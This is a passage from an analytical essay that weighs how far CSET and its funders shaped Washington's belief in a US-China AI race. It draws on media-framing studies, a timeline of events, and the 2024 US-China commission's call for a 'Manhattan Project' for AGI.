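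This evidence shows that companies used the fear of China, but not that they created it. Lobbyists tend to choose arguments their listeners already accept, and the companies often used this one for opposite ends. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, 2025) reports three positions on the same race. At a conference in September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but wanted American technology to spread around the world. Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulation.

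Politicians have also used competition with China to argue for a range of policies. Representative Brett Guthrie cited China's fast construction of high-speed rail at a hearing on broadband permits, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). A person quoted in the same article said that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" other policies that Congress should judge on their merits. Biden rejected one such argument in a July 2021 order on competition, which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was not to tolerate American ones.

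### "A dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the most direct attack on the idea of a race. He co-wrote papers on the risks of AI "arms race" language in 2018, and his 2025 article in The Wire China called the race to AGI misleading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length. He says a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the race idea is in the West. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly among US-based companies.

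He calls the story a "dangerous fiction" because Chinese leaders may decide they have to race to build AGI if American leaders act as though China is already racing. Writers in Lawfare also argue that competition in AI has no finish line, and that racing ahead can speed up competitors because other companies quickly copy or distill what the leader has learned.

The word "fiction" fits the Chinese government's aims much better than those of Chinese companies, some of which say openly that they want to build AGI. Some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics would also say that a government can race without announcing it. His argument is strongest about the American companies, which are plainly trying to beat one another.

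### Measuring race language

CSET is one of the few organizations to have counted how often people describe AI as a race. For *Mainframes*, its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019. They looked for phrases that presented AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent", and recorded whether each writer or speaker was using the idea to explain events, using it to urge a change, or criticizing it.

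The number of articles that used the idea of an AI race grew, but their share of AI articles peaked in 2015, four years before CSET opened. Most uses of the idea were explanatory. The Americans who most often used it to urge change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits Transformer's account fairly well.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise at CSET on a much larger scale. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI among 7.9 million from 325 American news sources, and compared the language of competition with three other ways of talking about the technology.

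| Way of describing AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames but still rare, with 1,702 uses, or about 1.4 percent of the AI articles over the whole period. Its share in 2020, CSET's second year, was close to that average. As in the first study, the share peaked in 2015 and then leveled off. Imbrie and colleagues suspected that foreign policy specialists adopted the competition frame first and that general audiences picked it up from them, though their data can't show that the specialists' use caused the wider use.

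The counts are rough. The software searched for words such as "battle" and "competition" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, which could catch a business rivalry or a programming contest. Three press-release services supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 percent, and Google was the organization these articles mentioned most. The studies also stop in 2020, before the chip controls and ChatGPT, and a report that changed one official's mind would not show up in them. The studies are decent evidence that CSET didn't start the talk of a race, but poor evidence about its later influence.

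The evidence from Congress is mostly qualitative. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions that senators and industry witnesses shared. This can show that the theme was present, but not whether it was growing. Members of both parties use such language. At a House hearing described in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

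*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the narrative mainly to governments and commentators who treat AI as a security matter. It also notes critics' view that the narrative serves commercial interests. A survey that asked the same officials the same questions about China in 2018 and 2022 would be better evidence than any of these studies, but no such survey is known.

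### The order of events

Talk of an AI race predates CSET, so CSET's research cannot have started it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* described growing talk of an AI "arms race" in May 2018 and cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which appeared two months after CSET opened, says that an AI race "has long since established itself".

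| Date | Event | Connection to CSET or its donors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China publishes its AI plan | None |
| September 2017 | Putin's remark | None |
| 2018 | Zuckerberg warns the Senate about Chinese companies | None |
| January 2019 | CSET opens | Open Philanthropy pays for it |
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues its final report | CSET's director is a member |
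| October 2022 | Chip export controls | CSET alumni help to write them |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" | No known link to CSET |
| Late 2024 | Amodei publishes "Machines of Loving Grace" | Credits its strategy to a draft from RAND, which the donors also funded |
| November 2024 | The US-China commission calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI | CSET staff are among its witnesses |
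| July 2025 | The White House publishes "Winning the AI Race" | None known |

The donors' circle had no part in starting Washington's sense of a race, but it was close to several of the events from 2021 to 2024. The perceived stakes changed in those years. In 2017 the worry was that China would lead an important industry and have better weapons. By 2024 some people in Washington believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

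Much of the vocabulary of the AI race came from researchers the donors had supported. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began, wrote about a "decisive strategic advantage" long before ChatGPT. As Triolo points out, Bostrom was discussing whether AI developers should work openly, and others turned the idea into a theory about the United States and China.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing to beat China. He then started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

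In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He later proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly, keep chips from their rivals, and offer the benefits to countries that joined them. Moskovitz, the main donor behind CSET, was also an early investor in Amodei's company, Anthropic. This is probably the best evidence for the critics, though they usually concentrate on CSET. The donors may have contributed more to the race through the belief that AGI was coming soon and would decide everything than through any estimate of China's strength.

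### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

The US-China commission's 2024 report turned this belief into an official recommendation. Its first proposal was that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Transformer describes him as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

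The 793-page report offers almost no support for Helberg's claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages about the recommendation. One sentence defines AGI both as AI that equals human abilities and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. The report also refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

CSET doesn't deserve much of the blame for this. Toner and Ding both argued against thinking in terms of a race in their 2019 testimony to the commission. Two people from CSET testified for the 2024 report, and an effective altruist who skimmed their statements found no clear call for a race, though the general tone seemed to lean that way. In April 2026, CSET's Andrew Lohn told the same commission that chips, models and finance were "areas of intense competition with China". *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes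 competition in parts of an industry, which is very different from a Manhattan Project.

The more worrying explanation is that the commission heard the arguments against a race and wasn't persuaded. Rendall and colleagues think its proposal would create the risk that China wins, that fear of falling behind starts a war, and that people lose control of AI they hurried to build. Much the same worries led the donors to fund CSET. Five years and about $100 million later, the commission, which CSET staff had advised more than once, was recommending what the donors had hoped to prevent.

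### Washington without CSET

Without CSET, officials would probably have believed in a race about as firmly as they did. They would still have had the 2017 plan, since DigiChina translated it, and Schmidt would still have led the national commission. Technology companies also had their own reasons to talk about China. The change of government in 2025 is a rough test. Most of the CSET alumni left, and Trump appointed people who disliked effective altruism, but the talk of a race grew louder. DeepSeek's release of R1 on the day Trump took office may also have contributed to that.

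Without this research, Washington's belief in an AI race would have rested on worse information. The Institute for Defense Analyses produced a low estimate of Chinese government spending on AI in 2020 without CSET's money, so somebody would have corrected the $70 billion figure, but probably later and for fewer readers. Officials would also have known less about which small companies supply the PLA. But they would have had fewer documents to cite for the claim that Beijing is determined to reach AGI, because Hannas and Chang did more than almost anyone to collect them.

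Without this research, policy would have differed more than belief. The rules on chipmaking equipment would probably have come anyway, since the first Trump administration and other think tanks were already moving in that direction. But the ban on selling the best AI chips to any Chinese buyer depended on a few officials, most of them from CSET, who were convinced before ChatGPT that computing power was important. Without them, the ban might have come a year or two later, after everyone else had learned the same thing from ChatGPT, or it might have covered only military buyers.
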